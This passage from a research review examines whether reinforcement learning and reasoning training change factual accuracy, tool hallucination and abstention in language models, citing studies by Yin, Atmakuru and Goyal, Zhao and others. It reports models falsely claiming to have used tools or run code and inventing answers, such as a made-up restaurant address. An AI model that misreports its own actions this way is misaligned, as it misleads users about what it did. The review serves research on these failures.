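- **Irrelevant tool:** The user's request needs one tool, but the model has only an unrelated one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

In both conditions, the model should say that it can't do what the user wants. DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies and counted a reply as a hallucination if the model claimed to have the missing tool, tried to use it, made up another one, or simply answered the question. The researchers checked some of these judgments by hand and agreed with the vast majority, but gave no exact figure.

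When asked to look up the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and found the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The reply gives a false address and falsely claims that the model used a tool, much as o3 claimed to have run code. A model might instead only write a call to a nonexistent function. The surrounding software would then return an error, and the user might never see a false statement. Both are tool hallucinations, but only the first is a factual error in the usual sense.

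Yin and colleagues removed requests that a model could answer from memory, so lost knowledge can't explain either kind of failure. A model can't know the current time in Park Forest Village from memory, for example. The test can therefore show whether training makes a model more likely to answer or act when it should decline, but not whether training makes it forget facts.

Yin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require tools. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. As the model got better at these tasks, its hallucination rate rose in both conditions. This result alone isn't surprising, because every training task came with the tools it needed. Using a tool was therefore always right, and declining never earned a reward.

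The next experiment by Yin and colleagues is more relevant because the training involved no tools. They trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Bottman and Oblomkov also used. Accuracy on new word problems improved, and tool hallucinations again rose in both conditions as training continued. Yin and colleagues plot these changes without giving exact rates. They conclude that rewarding confident chains of reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible inventions.

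A simpler possibility is that the model learned to end every reply with an answer, because word problems always have one. The judge counts any direct answer as a hallucination, so this habit alone would raise the score. In either case, training on mathematics changed how the model handled very different requests, and the guessing explanation depends on this kind of carry-over. But without a control run, such as one with the same number of updates and a random reward, the experiment can't show whether the rise depended on rewarding correct answers or would have followed from other training on the same problems.

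### Whether reasoning itself is responsible

To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues trained the model on SynTool twice, with the same data, reward and settings. It had to reason before calling a tool in one run and called tools directly in the other. The table also shows two attempts to repair the model that had learned to reason first. One added an instruction not to use tools that the user hadn't provided. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one, in this case an honest refusal over a reply that used an invented tool.

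| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | Score on SynTool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, plus instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, plus DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

With no tool available, the hallucination rate rose by 55 points in the run with reasoning and by 7 points in the run without it. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning and not with reinforcement learning in general. However, the model trained with reasoning also learned much more, gaining 0.23 on SynTool compared with 0.06 for the other model. For each 0.01 gained on SynTool, hallucinations rose by about 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 points without. These ratios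 assume a linear relationship, which we have no reason to expect, but reasoning may have increased hallucinations partly by making the training more effective. Comparing checkpoints with equal SynTool scores would be a better test.

This comparison also used tool training rather than mathematics. Yin and colleagues didn't repeat the GSM8K run without reasoning, so they can't tell whether reasoning caused that increase too.

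The model trained with reasoning kept most of its ability to follow instructions. Its score on IFEval, a test of basic instructions, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Even so, telling it not to use unavailable tools hardly helped. DPO helped much more, but it removed nearly half the gain on SynTool.

Supervised fine-tuning can produce the same problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hallucinated in 74.3% of requests with no tool and 78.7% of those with an irrelevant tool. Both rates are well above those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the two models are as poorly matched here as in Li and Ng's comparison. With no tool, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hallucinated in 62.5% of requests and its distilled counterpart in 96.3%. With an irrelevant tool, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already hallucinated in 99.7% of requests, which left almost no room for an increase.

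Asking a model to reason step by step had a smaller effect. Switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the hallucination rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one. Some reasoning models still rarely invented tools when none was available. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which has about a trillion weights, did so in 4.4% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 5.4% with its reasoning mode on. These rates were higher than those of their versions without reasoning (1.0% and 4.1%), but much lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 34.8% before any reasoning training.

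### What changed inside the model

Yin and colleagues looked for signs that training on mathematics had disturbed how the model processes requests for tools. They gave the same inputs to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after the GSM8K run and compared the activity in each layer, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA).

Suppose each row of a table *X* holds a layer's activity for one input before training, and *Y* holds the same after training. The products *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ then show how similar the layer's responses are to every pair of inputs. CKA compares these two patterns of similarity:

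CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) × HSIC(*L*, *L*))

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly two such patterns vary together. CKA is 1 if the pattern is the same after training and 0 if the patterns before and after training are unrelated.

CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. Yin and colleagues call the drop a collapse and suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages other abilities.

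That reading is plausible, but the measurement shows only that the model responds differently to tool requests, not that it has lost anything. Yin and colleagues also compared just two kinds of input and didn't measure factual questions. If factual questions had shown a similar drop, the change wouldn't be specific to tools, and if they had stayed above 0.9, the change would be hard to connect with factual errors.

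Their appendix makes the result less clear. When they made the same comparison for the model trained on SynTool, CKA fell to roughly 0.86 to 0.88 in the first few layers for both tool tasks and mathematics problems. The model's representations of the familiar tool tasks therefore changed about as much as those of the unfamiliar mathematics. So training does not always change a model's representations of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones.

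Yin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell correct replies from hallucinated ones using the GSM8K-trained model's internal activity. It worked best on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. There, it was right more than 64% of the time from layer 20 onwards, compared with averages of 52% and 54% on the outputs of each layer's two main components. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the signal is weak. The researchers acknowledge that these measurements don't fully explain why training on reasoning affects tool use.

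### Accuracy on questions with answers

Damani and colleagues scored answers to ordinary factual questions, which neither of the previous two experiments did, while studying how to train models to state their confidence. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with the usual reward for a correct answer and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The training raised its average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 56.1% to 72.9%.

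Average accuracy also rose outside mathematics, from 47.8% to 52.5% across SimpleQA, TriviaQA and three other datasets. If the model answered every question both times, its error rate fell from 52.2% to 47.5%. This run doesn't support the warning in Damani and colleagues' abstract that rewarding only correctness often makes models give more wrong answers in other domains.

However, only SimpleQA and TriviaQA mainly test knowledge stored in a model's weights. HotpotQA supplies passages to read, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and GPQA contains difficult science problems. Better reasoning on these three could hide some forgetting on the other two.

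DeepMath-Zero, which also started from Qwen2.5-7B, had one of the worst losses among the open models. It scored 20 points lower than its parent on TriviaQA in Yao and colleagues' comparison. If the same loss had happened here, scores on the other four sets would have had to rise by about 11 points on average to give the reported overall result. A gain that large is very unlikely on SimpleQA, where Yao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B got only 5% right. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics therefore doesn't always cause a loss as large as DeepMath-Zero's.

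The increase doesn't show that the model learned new facts either. Damani and colleagues asked a pretrained model to give its answer and its confidence in a set format, and training may only have made it better at following that format. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks in some models but not in others.

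Damani and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted answers into ten groups by the model's stated confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. On mathematics, the average gap shrank from 0.39 to 0.26 after training. On the other sets it grew from 0.45 to 0.49, even though the model got more questions right. But the model's confidence had barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even before training. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one about 53% of the time before training and 52% afterwards, compared with 50% by chance.

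Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to have reduced accuracy more than reinforcement learning did. Damani and colleagues trained two further models with a reward that also depended on stated confidence, one of which first went through SFT on about 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. The two models scored almost the same on mathematics, 72.2% with SFT and 72.7% without, but on the other five sets the model with SFT scored 43.8% and the one without it 50.9%. The researchers suggest that SFT made the model forget some of what it knew. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, however, the models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning did best, so the effect of SFT probably depends heavily on the examples.

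### Experiments still missing

None of these experiments trained a model only on software problems and then counted its factual errors, and results from mathematics may not apply to software. A program that calls an invented function usually fails when the checker runs it, so training on software could discourage at least this kind of invention. In a word problem, a false statement that doesn't affect the result doesn't lower the reward. But software training may encourage guessing just as much, since an unfinished program gets no more reward than a wrong one.

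The three experiments also leave two explanations untested. They didn't measure claims in long answers, so they can't show whether mathematics training makes a model produce more errors by increasing the number of claims in its answers. They also didn't check whether new errors repeat false statements from rewarded reasoning traces. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found evidence that models learn such statements, but the models were trained on knowledge questions. Training on knowledge questions can also improve recall. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on factual questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 64% to 70%.

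Yu and colleagues propose a matched comparison to test whether rewards make models more likely to answer. It starts several runs from the same checkpoint, randomly assigns them different rewards and uses several seeds. Researchers could grade replies to SimpleQA at each checkpoint during training to see whether mathematics training adds false answers. They could also make the model answer every question, to separate errors caused by guessing from those caused by lost recall.

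## Experiments that apply reinforcement learning to factual questions

Some models lost much of their TriviaQA score after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The method itself might damage factual recall, or the focus on mathematics might be responsible, because the model is rewarded for solving equations and not for recalling facts. Several researchers have applied the same algorithms and the same kind of reward to factual questions. If reinforcement learning damages recall regardless of the subject, scores on new factual questions should fall in these experiments too.

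### Recall without a reasoning trace

*Beyond Reasoning* trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer questions with a single name or phrase and no reasoning. The training used GRPO with five answers per question. A larger model compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0.

They trained and tested the models on four question sets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and PopQA (which includes many questions about obscure people and works). They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't improve just by memorizing answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

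| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9% | 30.2 → 46.4% | 23.5 → 31.4% | 5.4 → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9% | 22.8 → 36.9% | 21.1 → 27.5% | 3.6 → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9% | 21.4 → 34.1% | 17.0 → 22.3% | 4.2 → 3.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 16 points on every benchmark except SimpleQA, where it hardly changed. Llama answered about 15 fewer of the 2,192 questions correctly there, which could be due to chance. Larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion weights, gained 12 to 17 points on Natural Questions.

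Other training methods produced lower accuracy than reinforcement learning when applied to the same questions. On Natural Questions, Llama reached 29.5% after SFT on the reference answers and 30.5% after DPO, which used pairs of right and wrong answers. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly samples answers and imitates the right ones, reached 36.7%. SFT came close to reinforcement learning only on PopQA, where Llama scored 29.5% with SFT and 31.4% with reinforcement learning.

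These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't always harm recall. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than 10 points on TriviaQA after training on factual questions, whereas DeepMath-Zero, a related model trained on mathematics, lost 20. The training subject may explain much of the difference, but the two projects also used different starting checkpoints, prompts and training settings. None of the studies in this section made a matched comparison by training one copy of a model on facts and another on mathematics.

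*Beyond Reasoning* graded each answer as right or wrong, so abstentions counted as wrong. Llama's error rate on Natural Questions, excluding abstentions, therefore fell unless its abstentions dropped by more than 16 points. A drop that large seems unlikely because the prompt asked for a single name or phrase and didn't mention abstaining, but the researchers didn't report abstentions.

Clearer answers may account for some of the gain. The researchers compared the grader's judgments with those of people on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected 11 of the 56 answers that people accepted before training and only 5 of the 64 they accepted afterwards. Accuracy in this sample therefore rose by 14 points according to the grader and by 8 according to people. The sample is too small to show how much of the overall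 gain this explains.

### Facts that are hard to reach

According to *Beyond Reasoning*, training raised the probability of correct answers that the models already encoded but seldom produced, rather than teaching them new facts. To test this, the researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 128 answers to each from the version without this training.

On Natural Questions, training fixed about 52% of the errors when the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times among the 128 answers, about 84% when it appeared at least 65 times, and 6% to 13% even when it never appeared. With one or two tries, a trained model found as many right answers as an untrained one did with 16 to 32, but most of that advantage disappeared when both had 256 tries.

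A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Likewise, when factual accuracy falls after mathematics training, the model may still hold facts that it no longer produces on the first attempt.

The researchers think SimpleQA was an exception because the models almost never earned a reward. If every answer had a 5% chance of being right, about 23% of groups of five answers would contain a right one. The true share is probably lower, because a model's few right answers tend to come from the same few questions. SimpleQA also supplied only 2,000 training questions, compared with 10,000 each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

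Difficult questions were nevertheless the most useful on those two larger sets. Questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain on average. During training, the models eventually found some of the right answers, and the reward then made those answers more common.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested the same idea but separated training facts from test facts more strictly. They trained Qwen3-8B on PopQA questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large text collection. They tested it on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but which the model had got wrong in three attempts. The training and test questions asked about different kinds of relation, so practice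 on some people's birthplaces, for example, couldn't help the model with other people's birthplaces.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same training data raised it to only 1.0%. These percentages would fit 21 and 2 right answers on a test of 208 questions. Accuracy started at zero because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions the model had failed, so the model would probably get a few right by chance on any further attempt. The SFT result suggests that such chance successes were rare.

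The two studies got different results for rejection fine-tuning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, it performed much worse than GRPO. This gap suggested that models also need to learn from their wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods (9.6% against 10.1%) when they drew new samples for every batch of questions, but rejection fine-tuning reached only 2.4% when they reused samples from the start of training. *Beyond Reasoning* drew new samples at most 15 times per run, which may explain why the method did worse there. In both studies, models improved most when they learned from their own recent answers.

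### Training a model to reason towards a fact

Reasoning models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and this way of reasoning may not suit recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a hint of this in GPT-OSS-20B. Telling the model to think step by step raised its accuracy by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but didn't improve it on MATH, a set of competition problems.

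They then trained the model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning and let it reason before answering. An answer received 1 point if it matched the reference exactly, 0.5 points if it only contained the reference, and 0 points otherwise. Answers in the wrong format lost 0.1 points. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly and the share that were correct after another model extracted the answer from the reply.

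| Test | Exact match | Right after extraction |
|---|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6% | 60.1 → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2% | 30.7 → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0% | 25.5 → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3% | 3.5 → 4.1% |

Much of the improvement in exact matches came from giving the answer in the expected form. The last column, a better measure of recall, shows a gain of 10 points on TriviaQA and smaller gains elsewhere, though the gain on SimpleQA wasn't statistically significant. Like the scores in *Beyond Reasoning*, these don't separate abstentions from false answers.

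Imitating correct answers helped less. After SFT on its own successful reasoning traces, the model scored 63.8% on TriviaQA. When Ma and Hewitt trained it to give the reference answer without real reasoning, it scored only about 26%, compared with 45% for the original model without reasoning. SFT can therefore harm recall more than reinforcement learning does, even when the training questions are factual.

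Training on facts didn't make the model worse at mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 80.9% to 83.9% with the ordinary prompt and stayed at 80.4% with the instruction to think step by step.

Ma and Hewitt couldn't identify exactly how the reasoning had improved. The average trace on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model sometimes gave the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named a Pakistani writer called Abdul Hamid, while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling".

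Other successful traces included wrong guesses. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam, the trained model suggested Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly settling on Mexico. During training, such a trace would have earned a reward despite its errors.

### Whether models learn false statements from rewarded traces

Atmakuru and Goyal studied whether models learn the false claims in traces like this one. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on two sets of factual questions, with eight answers per question. For TriviaQA, they started from the developers' finished models. For QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles, they trained the models on the texts, then on examples of reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning.

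For each training question, Atmakuru and Goyal randomly chose a trace that had led to the right answer. They skipped questions that a model always or never got right, because these produce no update. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then looked for a false statement in the trace. It checked statements against the original text for QuALITY and against web pages for TriviaQA. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the TriviaQA statements that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as false and found that 98% were false.

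GPT-4.1-mini next turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question. In the paper's illustration, a trace correctly names Mount Everest but places it in Arizona. The new question asks where Everest is, and the options are Arizona and three other places. Atmakuru and Goyal put these questions to the model at the start of training and at eight later checkpoints. They call the share on which it chose the false statement its recall, and define

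memorization score = average recall after the statement appeared − recall just before

A score of 5 means that the model chose its own false statements 5 percentage points more often after training on them.

To check whether recall would have risen anyway, the researchers collected false statements from traces on 1,000 questions that they never used for training. They also tested false statements from training traces that ended in a wrong answer. The table gives the memorization scores.

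| Model | QuALITY: right answer | QuALITY: not trained on | QuALITY: wrong answer | TriviaQA: right answer | TriviaQA: not trained on | TriviaQA: wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 3.6 | 0.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.4 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 3.8 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
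| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Average | 5.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 |

Across both sets, the average score was 4.83 for false statements in rewarded traces and 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set. False statements in traces with wrong answers also came from training, but recall of them stayed about the same on QuALITY and fell on TriviaQA. Practice with the questions therefore can't explain why the models learned the rewarded falsehoods, and the reward is the most likely cause. Atmakuru and Goyal got similar scores when they replaced GRPO with PPO.

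The effect on any one statement was modest. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B chose the rewarded false statements 41% of the time just before training on them and 45% afterwards. But such statements were common in sampled traces with right answers, where 27% to 55% of sentences contained a false claim, depending on the model and the question set.

Models also became less likely to reject the false statements they had learned. When the researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", the models chose that option 7.23 points less often after being rewarded for the false statement. The average change on questions outside the training set was almost zero. A model can therefore learn a falsehood and become more willing to answer at the same time.

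In some cases, the model seems to have switched from the true answer to the false statement. Of 200 TriviaQA multiple-choice questions that the researchers inspected, 39 happened to include the true answer among the options. On these 39, the model's choices of the true answer fell from 27 to 15 during training, and its choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it is more direct evidence of a new factual error than a switch from one wrong option to another.

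### How one group reinforces a falsehood

Suppose a model answers the question about the dam eight times during training and gets it right once. Under Atmakuru and Goyal's reward, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.2, so the average is 0.3. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the right answer an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Every token in the successful trace receives the +2.6. If the model wrote that the dam was in Colombia, withdrew the claim and then answered "Mexico", the update would make the false claim more likely, along with the correction and the answer.

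This is consistent with Atmakuru and Goyal's comparison of statements that a model later retracted with statements it did not. On TriviaQA, the average memorization score was 3.8 for retracted statements and 3.9 for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the statements into the two groups with about 90% accuracy, so sorting errors are unlikely to have hidden a large difference. Although it is useful in mathematics for a model to try a method and abandon it, retracting a claim here did not protect against learning it.

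The calculation also suggests why difficult questions had a larger effect. If six of the eight answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only about +0.6, less than a quarter of the advantage when only one is right. Consistent with this, false statements from questions with fewer right answers generally had higher memorization scores. This creates a trade-off, because the hardest questions contributed most to better recall in *Beyond Reasoning*.

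The update does not reinforce every false statement in a successful trace. If the claim about Colombia also appears in some of the wrong answers, each of them offsets its reinforcement by about 0.4. If it appears in all seven, the effects cancel out. A group therefore tends to reinforce a falsehood that is more common among right answers than among wrong ones, and to discourage one that usually leads to a wrong answer.

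Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether the effect would fade or a common safeguard would prevent it. After a second pass through the training questions, the models generally retained the falsehoods about as well as when they had first learned them. The safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the starting model (a KL penalty), lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.7 to 5.1. They tried just one strength, a common but light setting, so a heavier penalty might work better.

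### How accuracy can rise at the same time

The models got better at answering new questions while they were learning these falsehoods. Over the first pass through the training data, average accuracy rose by about 7 points on QuALITY and 1.7 on TriviaQA.

These results are compatible because the accuracy tests score only the final answer, and many of the false statements concern other details. A model could learn to name Kipling as the author of *Plain Tales from the Hills* and also learn the wrong year for the book. Its accuracy would rise if the test question was about the author, and the new error would show up only if someone asked for the year.

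Training also weakened some falsehoods, as the negative scores for wrong answers on TriviaQA show, so the total number of false claims a model makes could go up or down. Atmakuru and Goyal followed selected statements and didn't estimate that total. Researchers could estimate it by having a model write long answers on many subjects before and after training, then checking every claim.

### What this can say about mathematics training

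The memorization scores don't measure how often a model will state a falsehood to a user. A multiple-choice question raises the subject and offers the false statement as an option. In ordinary use, the model might never mention Everest's location, or might mention the wrong one in its trace and correct it before answering. Atmakuru and Goyal warn against reading their scores as rates of hallucination in free writing. They also measured the probability that the models would generate each false statement in response to the original question, and it rose sharply after the relevant update. This probability is closer to ordinary use, but it isn't a count of false answers.

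More importantly, all of this training used factual questions, whose reasoning traces contain many claims about people, places and events. In mathematics, most claims concern the problem itself, for example that a number is even or that two triangles are similar. A false claim of this kind is more likely to lead to a wrong answer and lose the reward, and even if it doesn't, it wouldn't teach the model a falsehood about the world. Word problems and scientific exercises can involve more facts about the world, but Atmakuru and Goyal didn't measure how often models get such facts wrong in their reasoning on these tasks. Their experiments show that an outcome reward can teach a model its own false claims, but not that this happens often enough in mathematics or software training to raise error rates.

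## Tests of one model with more and less reasoning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes a model's weights and usually lengthens its reasoning traces. When a reasoning model makes more factual errors than its predecessor, either change could be responsible. Researchers can separate their effects by keeping the checkpoint fixed and varying only how much the model writes before it answers.

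In an invented example, a model answers directly before reinforcement learning and gets 20% of questions wrong. After training, it reasons first and gets 25% wrong. If the trained model would have got 28% wrong when answering directly, training added 8 percentage points and reasoning removed 3. If it would have got 18% wrong, training removed 2 points and reasoning added 7. The error rate rises by 5 points in both cases, but in the second, only reasoning at the time of use adds errors.

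Tests that vary the amount of reasoning at a fixed checkpoint measure the part of the total effect that comes from reasoning. Forgetting facts can't explain any difference they find, because the model's weights stay the same.

### How researchers vary the amount of reasoning

Some models let users turn reasoning on or off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns reasoning off in Qwen3 by putting an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, so the model goes straight to its answer. Qwen's developers taught their largest models both modes by fine-tuning them on a mixture of examples, then trained the smaller models to imitate the largest ones.

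Direct mode is therefore also a product of training and differs from the model before reinforcement learning. It may even be worse than that earlier model. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3's direct answers to numerical questions were less accurate than those of the previous generation, and suggests that adding the reasoning mode may have been the cause. If so, comparing the two modes overstates how much reasoning helps.

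Other models accept an effort level or a limit on reasoning tokens. With some open models, researchers add the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning, which makes it continue. The simplest method is to prompt the model to work through the question step by step before answering. This also works on models without reasoning training, but it changes the instructions as well as the length of the reply.

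### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search. The test used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people look up, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts (such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). The prompt told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. The paper's "hallucination ratio" is the error rate.

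More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. For example, o4-mini generated over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy almost didn't change. The error rate often rose. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B, but fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

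Most of these changes came from the models becoming more or less willing to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-OSS-20B got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined to answer 95% at low effort. Grok-3 mini changed in the opposite direction. When more reasoning removed one of its errors, it declined to answer 93% of the time and answered correctly only 7% of the time.

Long reasoning may still spoil a large share of right answers, even though 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions the model had declined. GPT-OSS-20B answers very few SimpleQA questions correctly (3.5% in Ma and Hewitt's test), so it had few right answers to lose. A 25-point rise in errors means at least 25 new errors per 100 questions, and the remaining 5% of those is about 1.3, which could be a large part of what the model had right. On the other two tests, though, more than 85% of its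 new errors were also on questions it had declined.

Zhao and colleagues read some of GPT-OSS-20B's traces to see why it became more willing to answer. In one, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, inventing supporting details as it reasoned. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias. On average, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier at high effort, but the high-effort traces had over eight times as many tokens, so the answer probably appeared after more tokens, not fewer. The model also wrote far more text after that point, in which it could convince itself that the answer was right.

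When Zhao and colleagues instead used extra computing to sample 15 separate answers and take a majority vote, error rates fell for all five models tested this way, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini. This was again mostly because the models abstained more. A single long chain of reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the total amount of computing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's result partly reflects the test design. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, the model sometimes ran out before it had finished reasoning and then abstained. In one case, it declined to answer a question about the size of a bail bond at 256 tokens but gave a confident wrong answer at 512. A low error rate at a tight limit may therefore only show that the model was cut off before it reached an answer, which is different from completing a short chain of reasoning.

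### Some reasoning compared with none

Zhao and colleagues also compared a small amount of reasoning with none. The table gives the SimpleQA results without reasoning and then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4% | 24.5 → 14.9% | 55.4 → 43.7% | 45 → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1% | 82.4 → 40.6% | 2.6 → 37.3% | 15 → 35% |
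| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4% | 29.1 → 48.1% | 58.3 → 29.5% | 30 → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9% | 37.5 → 46.3% | 39.5 → 27.8% | 38 → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3% | 77.1 → 30.0% | 19.1 → 66.7% | 5 → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4% | 48.6 → 33.1% | 47.4 → 63.5% | 8 → 9% |

Reasoning lowered the error rate for four of the six models. The two Qwen models made fewer errors only because they abstained more. GPT-5 answered more questions and still made fewer errors, because its precision rose so much. Gemini and Claude also answered more questions, but with nearly the same precision, so they made more errors.

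Only the first few hundred tokens of reasoning helped GPT-5. Its error rate fell from 24.5% to 14.9% at low effort, and a rise of 9 points at high effort would bring it back to about 24%. It still answered roughly twice as many questions correctly as it did without reasoning.

A limit on what reasoning can achieve helps to explain this pattern. Suppose that a question has *m* equally likely answers and that the trained model contains an amount of information *I* about which one is right. Zhao and colleagues prove that, however long the model reasons,

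probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2)/log *m*

For a birthday with 365 possible dates and a model that has no information about it, the bound puts the error rate at 88% or higher. The bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but no amount of reasoning can bring the error rate below it. A short trace may be enough for the model to recall what it knows, and a longer one then doesn't help. The proof concerns only accuracy, so it doesn't predict that a model will answer more often as it reasons for longer, and it was this increase in answering that raised the error rates.

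If long reasoning fails to help because the model lacks information, it should help when the model can look that information up. When GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its error rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points.

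### Why reasoning helps a model recall facts

It is surprising that reasoning helps at all with a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", which a person either knows or doesn't. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set written from simple templates. For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers with reasoning on and 100 with it off, and checked whether any answer in each set was correct.

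Reasoning made every model more likely to produce a right answer on both sets of questions, and in some cases it nearly doubled the share of questions for which a right answer appeared. It didn't clearly help more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones. Reasoning therefore seems to have mainly helped the models recall facts they already stored.

Part of the benefit came from computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With the model's real traces, average accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler produced most of the single-attempt gain. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the extra tokens mattered, not just the reasoning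 mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

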